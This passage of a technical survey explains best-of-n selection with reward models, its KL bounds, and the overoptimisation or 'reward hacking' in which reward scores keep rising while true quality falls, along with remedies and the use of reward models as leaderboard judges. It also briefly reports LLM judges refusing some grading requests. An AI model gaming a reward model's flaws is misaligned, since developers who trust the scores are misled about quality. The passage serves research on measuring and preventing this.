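This is never more than n times the probability that the policy gives y by itself.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far selection moves the output. It is the average, over the answers best-of-n returns, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the policy. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing, and a value of 1.84 means the returned answers are typically about six times as likely under best-of-n as under the policy. Developers usually want a small value, because a policy that has moved little has probably kept most of its abilities.

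For best-of-n there is a simple bound:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived by replacing each answer's score with its percentile u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If the policy almost never repeats an answer, the percentiles of its answers are spread evenly, with density 1, and the winner's percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of the ratio of the winner's density to the even one is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, so the average of the whole expression is log n − (n − 1)/n.

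Earlier papers treated the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n as exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound, using a policy that gives one of two answers with equal probability. With this policy, best-of-4 picks the better answer 15 times out of 16, so the KL divergence is 0.46, while the formula gives 0.64. As n increases, the formula's value keeps growing, but the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, because a policy rarely repeats them word for word.

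Beirami and colleagues also proved that, by the scores used for selection, the best of n answers beats a new answer from the policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time. That limit is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98% for n = 64. Going from 16 to 64 quadruples the computation and raises the bound on the KL divergence from 1.84 to 3.17, but adds at most about four wins per hundred comparisons.

### A rare flaw that scores well

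Those win rates rely on the reward model's own opinion. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers contain some flaw that the reward model scores above everything else, such as a confident invented citation. A flawed answer then wins whenever at least one of the n answers is flawed, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. To see the effect on quality, suppose also that flawed answers are worth 0, that the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model ranks the rest perfectly:

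| n | Bound on KL divergence | Chance that a flawed answer wins | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 8% | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 28% | 0.68 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 73% | 0.27 |

Quality peaks at 0.76 when n is 7, and from n = 34 the user would do better with a single unselected answer. The winner's average score keeps rising even as quality falls. This is overoptimisation, which many papers call reward hacking. The reward model in the example is good by ordinary standards, since it orders 96% of random pairs correctly. It fails only on pairs with one flawed answer, but best-of-n selects for those flawed answers.

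Random errors would do less damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyzes the case in which a score equals true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in quality, so quality never falls as the score rises. Quality can fall only if the errors are of a different kind, such as errors concentrated among the highest-scoring answers.

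### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also made the first careful measurement of overoptimisation. They needed too many comparisons to pay for human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team kept 10,000 pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

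The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the policy's average gold score set to zero, the curve for best-of-n was

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The team chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it predicted results up to 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. A proxy whose peak came at n = 16 would therefore do no good at about n = 4,200. That is a much slower decline than in the flaw example, so the example should not be taken as typical.

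Larger proxies and more training data both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With reinforcement learning against the same proxies, the gold score also rose and then fell, but at much larger KL divergences, so a KL limit that suits one method can't be carried over to the other.

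In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with an open reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the gold standard. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and tested n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. The highest gold score each proxy reached grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, but M and √M fitted much worse.

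The theory also explains why a fixed n can't suit every reward model. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the gain is at most a constant times the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Once the KL divergence exceeds that logarithm, generating more answers can't raise the limit and may make the result worse.

Both studies use another reward model as the "truth", so they cannot detect flaws that this gold model shares with its proxies. Tests with known answers avoid this problem. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small policies write 512 answers to each of 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K. They selected answers with OASST-RM-2.1, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The average score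 of the selected answers kept rising with n while accuracy peaked and then fell, so a developer who watched only the score would not know when to stop increasing n.

### Finding the turning point

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction. The reward model has often overestimated the highest-scoring answer, just as the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. They assume that no two answers have the same score and convert scores to percentiles, as in the derivation of the KL bound. Their main theorem is that as n grows, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

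This leaves four possibilities: quality keeps rising, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or keeps falling. Khalaf and colleagues call overoptimisation inevitable, but if quality keeps rising, the reward model never becomes harmful.

The theorem also requires that quality change direction at most once along the ranking, a condition the paper leaves out. Without it, average quality can change direction more than once as n grows. Suppose quality improves steadily up to about the 95th percentile, and the answers above that are worthless except for the top 0.1%, which are excellent. Average quality then rises for small n, is poor at n = 50, and is excellent at n = 5,000.

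When true quality has a single peak, a developer can look for it with HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues. HedgeTune takes a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and true scores, and calculates the n at which true quality stops rising. The true scores can come from a stronger, slower judge because the developer needs them only once.

The team tested this with reward models of 44 million parameters, which they trained on labels from a larger model, AlpacaRM. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In runs where quality rose and then fell as n increased, tuning n avoided the decline. In runs where the small model disagreed with AlpacaRM throughout, the best choice was not to select. The team didn't use a published reward model to select answers, so these results don't show the n at which quality would peak with ArmoRM, for example.

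Schweisthal and colleagues need less information because they use only one answer with a known true reward for each prompt. They generate extra answers to find the known answer's percentile, u, and weight its reward by roughly n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is how much more often best-of-n would return it. A second estimate, from a model that predicts the rewards, makes the result more precise. Their cautious rule picks the n with the largest improvement that the data support at a chosen confidence level, or n = 1 if the data support no improvement. With OASST-RM-2.1 and the policy Qwen3.5-4B, this rule made harmful choices less often than picking the n with the highest estimated quality, and both did much better than always using n = 256.

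The estimate is less precise when n is large. At n = 256, an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of about 20, while one at the 95th has almost none, so the estimate depends on very few examples. In a simulation, the 95% confidence interval was nearly nine times as wide at n = 256 as at n = 8.

### Is best-of-n optimal?

Even with the best n, another way of using the same scores might give better answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that it can. They assume that every answer has a true reward, and they judge a method by how far its average true reward falls short of that of some better policy. They make two further assumptions:

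- The reward model is accurate on typical answers. Its mean squared error on answers from the policy is ε².
- The policy has a reasonable chance of writing what the better policy would write. The coverage number, C, measures how many times likelier the better policy's answers are under that policy than under the original one, on average.

Leaving out constants and a logarithm, they show that the shortfall of best-of-n is at most

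C/n + ε√n.

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a good answer is more likely to turn up. The second grows because best-of-n can make a misjudged answer up to n times as likely. Balancing the two gives a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-n can't do better at any n. Their method achieves order ε, which they prove to be the best possible. If ε is 0.01, the shortfalls are roughly 0.05 for best-of-n and 0.01 for their method, again ignoring constants.

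The method uses rejection sampling. It generates and scores a batch of answers, then calculates a threshold from the scores. Answers that score below the threshold get a weight of zero, and the others get weights proportional to how far their scores exceed it. The method then goes through the batch, accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. A very high score improves an answer's chances but doesn't guarantee that it is chosen. Once the batch is large enough, generating more answers hardly changes the result.

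The developer has to generate somewhat more answers, on the order of 1/ε instead of 1/ε^(2/3), and choose a second setting that controls how strict the threshold is. The best value for this setting depends on ε and C, which the developer usually doesn't know.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with four open reward models, using Microsoft's small model Phi-3-Mini as the policy. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the policy alone, with up to 8,192 answers per question. MMLU here means that test's maths and chemistry questions, and MATH is a set of harder maths problems. The first number in each cell is for best-of-n and the second for rejection sampling:

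| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6, +0.9 | −5.6, −0.7 | +3.3, +3.4 |
| Gemma-based, 2 billion | +4.1, +5.6 | +7.6, +14.3 | +15.4, +18.4 |
| Llama-based, 3 billion | +12.1, +12.0 | +25.4, +24.5 | +41.7, +41.5 |
| ArmoRM | +13.1, +12.4 | +16.2, +21.1 | +21.7, +26.7 |

The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of method. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n was less accurate than no selection on two of the three tests. With ArmoRM, it still helped on all three at n = 8,192. The comparison of methods favours rejection sampling, because the team used the best setting for it but kept n fixed for best-of-n. Many of the differences are also within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues point out that, under their theory, the methods should differ little on questions like these, because well-tuned best-of-n is already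 close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Adam Block also co-wrote the paper by Huang and colleagues, so he is partly revising his own earlier view. Sriraman and Block measure performance by win rate instead of average true reward. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which the selected answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the policy. They also replace the reward model's squared error with pairwise error, which is how often the reward model and the truth disagree about the order of two typical answers. Under these measures, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

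Their bound, like the earlier one, has one term that shrinks as good answers appear and another that is roughly n times the pairwise error. In the 2% example the pairwise error is about 0.04, so the second term is 0.16 at n = 4 but above 1 at n = 64, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Best-of-n is still vulnerable to overoptimisation, and according to both papers n needs tuning.

The disagreement is about what counts as a good result. Suppose method A's answer scores 0.1 points higher than method B's on 95 prompts out of 100 but 10 points lower on the other five. Sriraman and Block's criterion favours A because it wins 95% of the comparisons, while Huang and colleagues' favours B because A's average is 0.4 points lower.

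Sriraman and Block argue that win rate fits reward models better. Developers train these models on comparisons and usually evaluate chatbots the same way, so a true numerical reward may not exist. Squared error also depends on things that don't affect which answer is selected, such as a constant added to the score of every answer to a prompt. Training on preference pairs therefore can't provide everything that Huang and colleagues' assumption requires.

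These reasons are good for predicting which of two poems people prefer, but weaker when a bad answer could do serious harm, because a dangerous drug dose and a clumsy sentence each count as one loss. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a good average reward. The proof that best-of-n is optimal therefore offers little reassurance to a developer worried about rare disasters.

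Sriraman and Block also propose a simpler remedy than rejection sampling: choosing at random from a fixed top fraction of the answers. In the 2% example, a developer could generate 100 answers and pick one of the top 20. About two of those 20 would be flawed, so the developer would pick a flawed one about 10% of the time, and average quality would be about 0.8. With plain best-of-n, average quality never exceeds 0.76, and with 100 answers the method would return a flawed one 87% of the time. Generating more than 100 answers would do no harm, but the developer would have to choose the fraction well, and most of the extra answers would be wasted.

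### Soft selection

Soft best-of-n also chooses at random, but gives higher-scoring answers better odds:

P(choose answer i) = e^(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λrⱼ),

where rᵢ is the score of answer i. When λ is zero, every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. It needs no extra generation or scoring, but the developer now has to choose λ as well as n.

The prompt offset cancels out of this formula, but the scale of the scores still affects the result. With λ = 1, a gap of 4 points, typical of the older Skywork model, makes the better answer 55 times as likely as the other. A gap of 0.05, typical of ArmoRM, barely changes the odds. A λ that works for one reward model may therefore be useless for another.

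Khalaf and colleagues tested soft selection on 60,000 answers to one prompt, in a simulation where the scores were misleading only for the top 5% of answers. Once n reached about 50, soft selection with the best λ gave an average true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. Results from robotics are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried four settings with 75 candidates on 60 robot tasks and found that no setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error.

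Another option is to penalise answers that have a low probability under the policy. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a version that adds the logarithm of this probability to the answer's score. This needs access to the policy's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results, for example by taking the median. This helps when the models make different mistakes. Suppose three reward models each overrate 2% of answers, independently of one another. The median is badly wrong only when at least two of them overrate the same answer, which happens for about 0.12% of answers. With n = 64 candidates, the chance of including at least one such answer is about 7%, compared with 73% for one model. If all three models overrate the same answers, the chance stays at 73%.

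Open reward models may well share flaws, since many of them descend from the same few base models. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Scoring with three models of equal size takes three times as much compute as scoring with one. Before taking the median of their scores, the developer also has to fix each model's prompt offset, as Eisenstein and colleagues did.

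### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, start from the idea that a reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar answers. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the policy. Its predictions are accurate on familiar answers but tend to be wrong on strange ones. The method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result. Training the second network requires prompts but no preference labels. Each answer then needs up to two more passes through parts of these networks, which takes about as much compute as scoring it again.

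The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and mainly the OASST reward model. The second network learned only from GSM8K problems, but the team also tested it on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
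|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and improved the best result. On the other two tests, it worked better without the reward model. On BigBench-Hard at large n, OASST's scores did more harm than good, and a modest correction could not fix them. OASST is also small and old. The team chose it because it did better on GSM8K than two small Skywork-Reward-V2 models, whose accuracy also rose and then fell. They did not report how much the penalty would help a stronger reward model.

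Some of the benefit may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number in a particular format. In one of the team's examples, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and incorrectly formatted, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. A network trained on typical answers learns the usual format, which helps on tests that require one. An unusual format would be a poor reason to reject open-ended writing such as a poem, which the experiments didn't cover.

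## Judging models and ranking them on leaderboards

Best-of-n uses a reward model to compare answers from one language model. Researchers also use reward models to compare different language models, by giving each the same prompts and scoring all the answers. To rank chatbots or image generators, they have to combine scores from many prompts into one figure for each model. Leaderboards such as RewardBench instead rank the reward models themselves, by how often they agree with known preferences. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests reward models in a similar way, alongside LLM judges. The reward model scores two answers separately, and its choice counts as correct if the better answer got the higher score.

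### Mean reward and win rate

Researchers usually report either a model's mean reward over all the prompts or its win rate against another model. The two can disagree:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 4.0 | −5.0 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 2.3 | −1.3 |

Model A beats model B on two of three prompts but has the lower mean, because its third answer scored 5 points below B's. If that answer was dangerous advice, the mean is the better measure, because it reflects the size of the failure. If the reward model merely gives bullet points low scores, the win rate is better, because the low score counts as only one loss. The scores don't show which happened, and even a gap of 5 doesn't necessarily mean that B's answer was much better.

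A compromise is to convert each score gap into a predicted preference with the Bradley-Terry formula and average the results. A lead of 0.5 becomes 62% and a deficit of 5 becomes 0.7%, so A's average is 42% and B ranks higher. Larger gaps still count for more, but only up to a limit. This works only if the reward model's scores are on a suitable scale for the formula. ArmoRM's scores are usually so close together that most comparisons would fall between 50% and 53%.

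Win rates can also fail to rank models when there are more than two. Suppose the scores put three models in the order A, B, C on one prompt, B, C, A on the next and C, A, B on the last. Then A beats B on two prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so the win rates give no ranking. Mean reward always gives a ranking, apart from ties.

Leaderboards that use LLM judges have the same difficulty. Some compare every model with one fixed opponent, called the anchor, as AlpacaEval 2 does with GPT-4 Turbo. Others fit a Bradley-Terry strength to each model. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that win ratios and Bradley-Terry strengths rank models in mostly the same order. The choice of anchor can matter more than the choice between these two methods. Almost every model loses almost every time to a very strong anchor, so the win rates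 bunch together near zero. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) argues for an anchor of middling strength.

### Image preference models as metrics

Reward models are standard judges in research on text-to-image generators. *Ctrl-Z Sampling* (2025) describes PickScore, ImageReward, the second version of the Human Preference Score (HPSv2) and the LAION-Aesthetics score as "commonly adopted" metrics. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026), from November 2026, still uses all four. The first three take a prompt and an image, and all three learned from human comparisons:

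| Metric | Base model | Human preference data |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP | About 500,000 comparisons from users of a public website |
| ImageReward | BLIP | About 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 choices on 433,760 pairs of images |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | About 1 million comparisons |

The HPSv2 figures come from *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025) and the others from *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026). CLIP and BLIP are older networks that relate images to text.

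These metrics reward somewhat different things. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes the annotation instructions for two of them. ImageReward's annotators rated each image for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the images overall. HPSv2's annotators ranked images on quality and on match with the prompt, with quality taking precedence. HPSv2 could therefore give a high score to a beautiful picture of two cats even if the prompt asked for three.

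Reporting several metrics gives only partial protection against the quirks of any one of them, because some share a base model. PickScore and HPSv2 both build on CLIP. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor does too, according to *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025). If CLIP represents some kinds of image poorly, all three may make the same mistake, and their agreement would then be weak evidence.

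The LAION-Aesthetics score does not depend on the prompt. Taylor and colleagues cite one study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training examples, that measured the damage by the share of generated images scoring above 6.5. Unlike the mean or the win rate, this share depends only on whether each image crosses the threshold. Raising an image's score from 4.0 to 6.4 therefore leaves the share unchanged, although a much smaller rise from 6.4 to 6.6 increases it. Because the predictor gives realistic pictures higher scores, a generator could also increase its share just by producing fewer abstract ones.

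### Reward-model judges for text

PairRM, from *LLM-Blender* (2023), is an early example for text. The project used its pairwise ranker to order the answers that 11 language models gave to the same prompts. It measured the ranker's success by correlation with a GPT model's ranking, so the result shows agreement with an LLM judge, not with people.

In *Alignment, Simplified*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) use open reward models in a way that seems more typical of recent research. Their method changes a language model's internal activations while it writes, to make its answers more helpful, harmless or humorous. They used GPT-4 as the judge for their main comparisons, but to test control over these three qualities, they scored answers to 300 prompts with open reward models from Hugging Face and reported the mean reward for each quality. By these scores, their method beat a version of the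 model trained with RLHF.

The same paper reports both mean reward and win rate. The method first has a language model write pairs of answers, one as a helpful agent and one as a harmful agent. A Skywork reward model gave the helpful answers higher average scores, and they won more than 55% of pairs in every setting. Adila and colleagues take this as strong support for the quality of their data. But at a win rate of 55%, the answer meant to be harmful scored higher in nearly half the pairs, which the difference in means doesn't show.

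LLM judges seem to be much more common than reward models for ranking chatbots. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use them, and *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) calls the approach a "now-common practice". Nobody appears to have counted how many papers use a reward model as the judge. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, searched Google Scholar and found that the number of papers containing "reward model" or "LLM-as-a-judge" had grown steeply, but those figures include reward models used for training. The evidence suggests that reward models are routinely used to judge images, while for chatbots they mostly provide extra measurements alongside an LLM judge.

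### Circular evaluation

If a developer selects training data with a reward model and then evaluates the trained policy with the same reward model, the score can't separate real improvement from the reward model's errors. The selected answers tend to be better than the rest, but they also contain more of whatever the reward model overrates, such as length or a confident tone. The policy learns both, and both raise its mean reward. This problem, which is overoptimisation from the evaluator's perspective, also arises when the developer uses the reward model to train the policy by RLHF or to choose its answers by best-of-n.

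Switching to another reward model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose both judges' errors are random noise of the kind that Gao and colleagues analysed, with the same variance as true quality, so that only half of any gain in the first judge's score is real. If selection raises that score by g and the two judges' errors have correlation ρ, then on average

the second judge's score rises by (1 + ρ)g/2.

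When ρ is 0, the second judge's estimate of the gain is correct. When ρ is 0.5, the estimate is 50% too high, and when ρ is 1, it is twice the true gain, as the first judge's is. The developer usually doesn't know ρ, but a shared base model, shared training data or a shared source of labels is a warning sign. For instance, GPT-4o helped weight the training pairs of INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, so it is not a fully independent check on that reward model.

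The LAION-Aesthetics predictor creates the same problem for image generators, because researchers use it both to select training images and to score generated ones. A generator trained on images the predictor selected, as the first versions of Stable Diffusion were, has an advantage in that scoring over one trained on a random sample, regardless of which generator's pictures people prefer.

### Measuring the inflation

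The clearest measurements of how scores are distorted when developers use the same metric to build a system and to evaluate it come from machine translation. Researchers in that field score translations with neural networks trained on human ratings, which closely resemble reward models. Developers also use these metrics to select training data and to choose among candidate translations. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) tests both uses and calls the distortion "metric interference".

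For the first test, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2B four times to translate. Each version learned from 80,000 examples out of a pool of 10 million. One set was random, and the other three were the top choices of the metrics CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. The team then scored the four versions' translations from English to Chinese with the same three metrics. Higher is better for the first two, but MetricX estimates errors, so lower is better:

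| Training data | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 |
| Chosen by CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| Chosen by xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 |
| Chosen by MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 |

Each of the three metrics gives its highest score to the model trained on data selected with that metric. Every filter beat random selection on all three, and most of the other metrics the team tried support this, so the gain from filtering is probably real. But a developer looking for the best filter would get a different answer from each of the three.

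The second test used minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which a model generates several translations, a metric compares each with all the others, and the system returns the one with the best average score. The team generated 20 candidates with a translation model called Tower-v2-7B and compared the selected translations with the model's ordinary output, which takes the most likely token at each step. With COMET as the metric, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4. The score from another neural metric, BLEURT, fell from 72.9 to 72.6, and chrF, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. With BLEURT as the metric, the BLEURT score rose to 74.3 and the COMET score fell slightly.

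Pombal and colleagues cite earlier research finding that a COMET gain of more than one point usually means people would prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time. They warn that this rule no longer holds when COMET has chosen the output. LLM judges had the same weakness. When the open judge Prometheus 2 was used to select Chinese-to-English translations, the average grade it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET and chrF scores both fell.

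A fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because a good translation can use different words from the reference. Human ratings give a better test. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each passage and selected among them with many different metrics. They compared the results with ordinary output, averaged over 14 language pairs:

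| Evaluation metric | Ordinary output | Selected with MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 50.3 |

MetricX's estimate of translation errors fell by more than half, and two other neural metrics also showed clear gains. Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. They found no improvement over ordinary output in translations selected with a single metric. A developer who selected translations with MetricX and checked them with XCOMET, following the common advice to evaluate with a different metric, would still have reported an improvement that the raters didn't find.

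Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the metrics favoured fluent but inaccurate translations. Selection did help when they chose the candidate with the best average rank across several metrics. The raters found significantly fewer errors in translations chosen this way than in ordinary output.

Pombal and colleagues propose correcting the inflated score instead. Their method, MintAdjust, is fitted to systems that didn't use the metric in question and predicts that metric's score from the scores of other metrics. For a system that did use it, the prediction replaces the actual score. On human-rated translations from a 2024 competition, MintAdjust ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. It doesn't need human ratings, but it needs other metrics that the selection has affected less, which the results above show can be hard to find.

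There is less direct evidence for chatbots. One example is the maths experiment by Schweisthal and colleagues, in which scores kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. But the amount of inflation found in translation can't be assumed to hold for chatbots, because it depends on how strong the selection was and how good the metric is. Selecting training data distorted the scores less than selecting the output directly, as Pombal and colleagues had expected.

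### Close contests and disputed answers

A judge that had no part in training still has to separate models that are close in quality. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how well reward models do this on open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They chose 50 prompts and collected 25 human ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for each of 15 answers per prompt. They also collected 25 human judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared the average human judgements with scores from six reward models near the top of RewardBench, and with four versions of an LLM judge.

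Across all 750 rated answers, the correlation with the average human rating was modest, at 0.39 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 and 0.43 for GPT-4o asked about overall quality. For both reward models and LLM judges, the correlation dropped substantially among answers that people rated about equally and among answers on which the raters disagreed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally well on average.

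Part of the drop would be expected with any judge. If all the answers in a group have nearly the same average rating, the remaining differences are small and depend partly on which 25 people took part, so even a very good judge would have a low correlation. The study still points to a real problem for leaderboards, because a win rate counts every difference in scores as a full win, however small. A reward model with a slight bias toward one style could give a model 60% of the wins over a rival that people like just as much.

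Such close contests may be common, because the study also found that 25 language models gave strikingly similar answers. On the prompt about time, most of the metaphors were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group described time as a weaver. When two models write almost the same metaphor, a tie would be the better result, but scores with several decimal places are almost never equal.

Errors among the highest-scoring answers matter too, especially if a developer has tuned one of the models on the scores. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, propose a measure of this called RETA. For each prompt, they take the answers in a reward model's top fraction η and compare their true quality with the average for all answers:

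RETA(η) = average over prompts of [mean quality of the top η of answers / mean quality of all answers].

If answers to a prompt have an average quality of 6.0 and the 5% that the reward model scores highest average 6.6, the ratio for that prompt is 1.1. A ratio of 1 means the reward model selects no better than chance. Chen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat to generate 256 answers to each of 100 prompts about everyday help, and used GPT-4 Turbo's grades as the true quality.

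They argue that accuracy on preference pairs doesn't necessarily show this kind of reliability, and the earlier example of the 2% flaw supports them. They also found that best-of-n curves are unstable, because each curve follows only the top-ranked answer and changes considerably if it follows the second-best instead. RETA averages over many answers. Anyone can test a new reward model on the stored grades without paying for new ones.

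RETA has two limits as evidence about leaderboards. It treats GPT-4 Turbo's judgments as the truth, so a reward model that shared GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes would look reliable. It also compares answers from one older model, so a reward model could be good at picking that model's best answers and still favour one chatbot's style over another's.

### Small specialised metrics

Gehrmann argues that people who build reward models and people who build evaluation metrics are solving much the same problem without reading each other's work. In his analysis of research papers from 2021 to 2025, citations between the fields made up fewer than 10% of the total. To show what this costs, he took a translation test for reward models that had no translation metric among its entrants, and added CometKiwi. This metric dates from 2022 and has 550 million parameters. The test asks which of two translations human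 raters scored higher. These are the percentages correct on its harder half, with the two best language models from the original test:

| Judge | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi scored highest on English to Chinese and came within a point of the best on English to German. It was last on both pairs that translate into English, by 18 points on Chinese to English, and it averaged 68%, against about 72% for the other two models. This is impressive for a model of its size and age, but it supports using CometKiwi only for some language pairs. The other two were general language models acting as judges, so the test doesn't compare CometKiwi with a conventional reward model such as ArmoRM.

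Gehrmann's second test measured how well models judge whether a source article supports a summary. A model trained on human judgements for this task had a correlation of 0.59 with the human labels. The general language models he prompted, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached between 0.42 and 0.50. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may have closed the gap.

He also gives a reason to doubt general reward models as judges across organisations. A metric usually measures something narrow, such as translation accuracy, but a chatbot's reward model also has to reflect its developer's policies, including when to refuse a request. If two companies have different refusal policies, a reward model trained on one company's policies will give the other's chatbot lower scores for following its own.

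### The case for a fixed open judge

Open reward models are cheap to run as judges because they score an answer in a single pass, without generating a written explanation. The saving is not always decisive, since Chen and colleagues paid about $200 for GPT-4 Turbo to grade their 25,600 answers, which is affordable for one benchmark. It matters more to a developer who wants to score thousands of answers from every intermediate version of a model.

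Downloaded weights also stay the same, so someone who keeps a copy can score a new model next year and compare it with this year's results. A company that sells access to an LLM judge can update or withdraw it, perhaps without notice, and rankings may then change even if the ranked models haven't.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five LLM judges' rankings of the same nine systems with a ranking based on human votes. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, two judges put 2 in the wrong order, two others got 6 wrong, and one got 15 wrong, not far from the 18 that a random ranking would average. The low-cost models Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with people more closely than Anthropic's larger, more expensive Opus and Sonnet did. Opus also refused 76 of its 10,000 requests and Sonnet 39, whereas a conventional reward model returns a score for any text.

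Swapping one reward model for another could change a ranking just as much. Keeping the same judge rules out one explanation for a change in the results, though it doesn't make the judge accurate. Under some conditions, a constant judge can be wrong quite often and still rank models correctly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* proves that constant behaviour is enough to rank models correctly when the judge gives only two grades, such as pass and fail.

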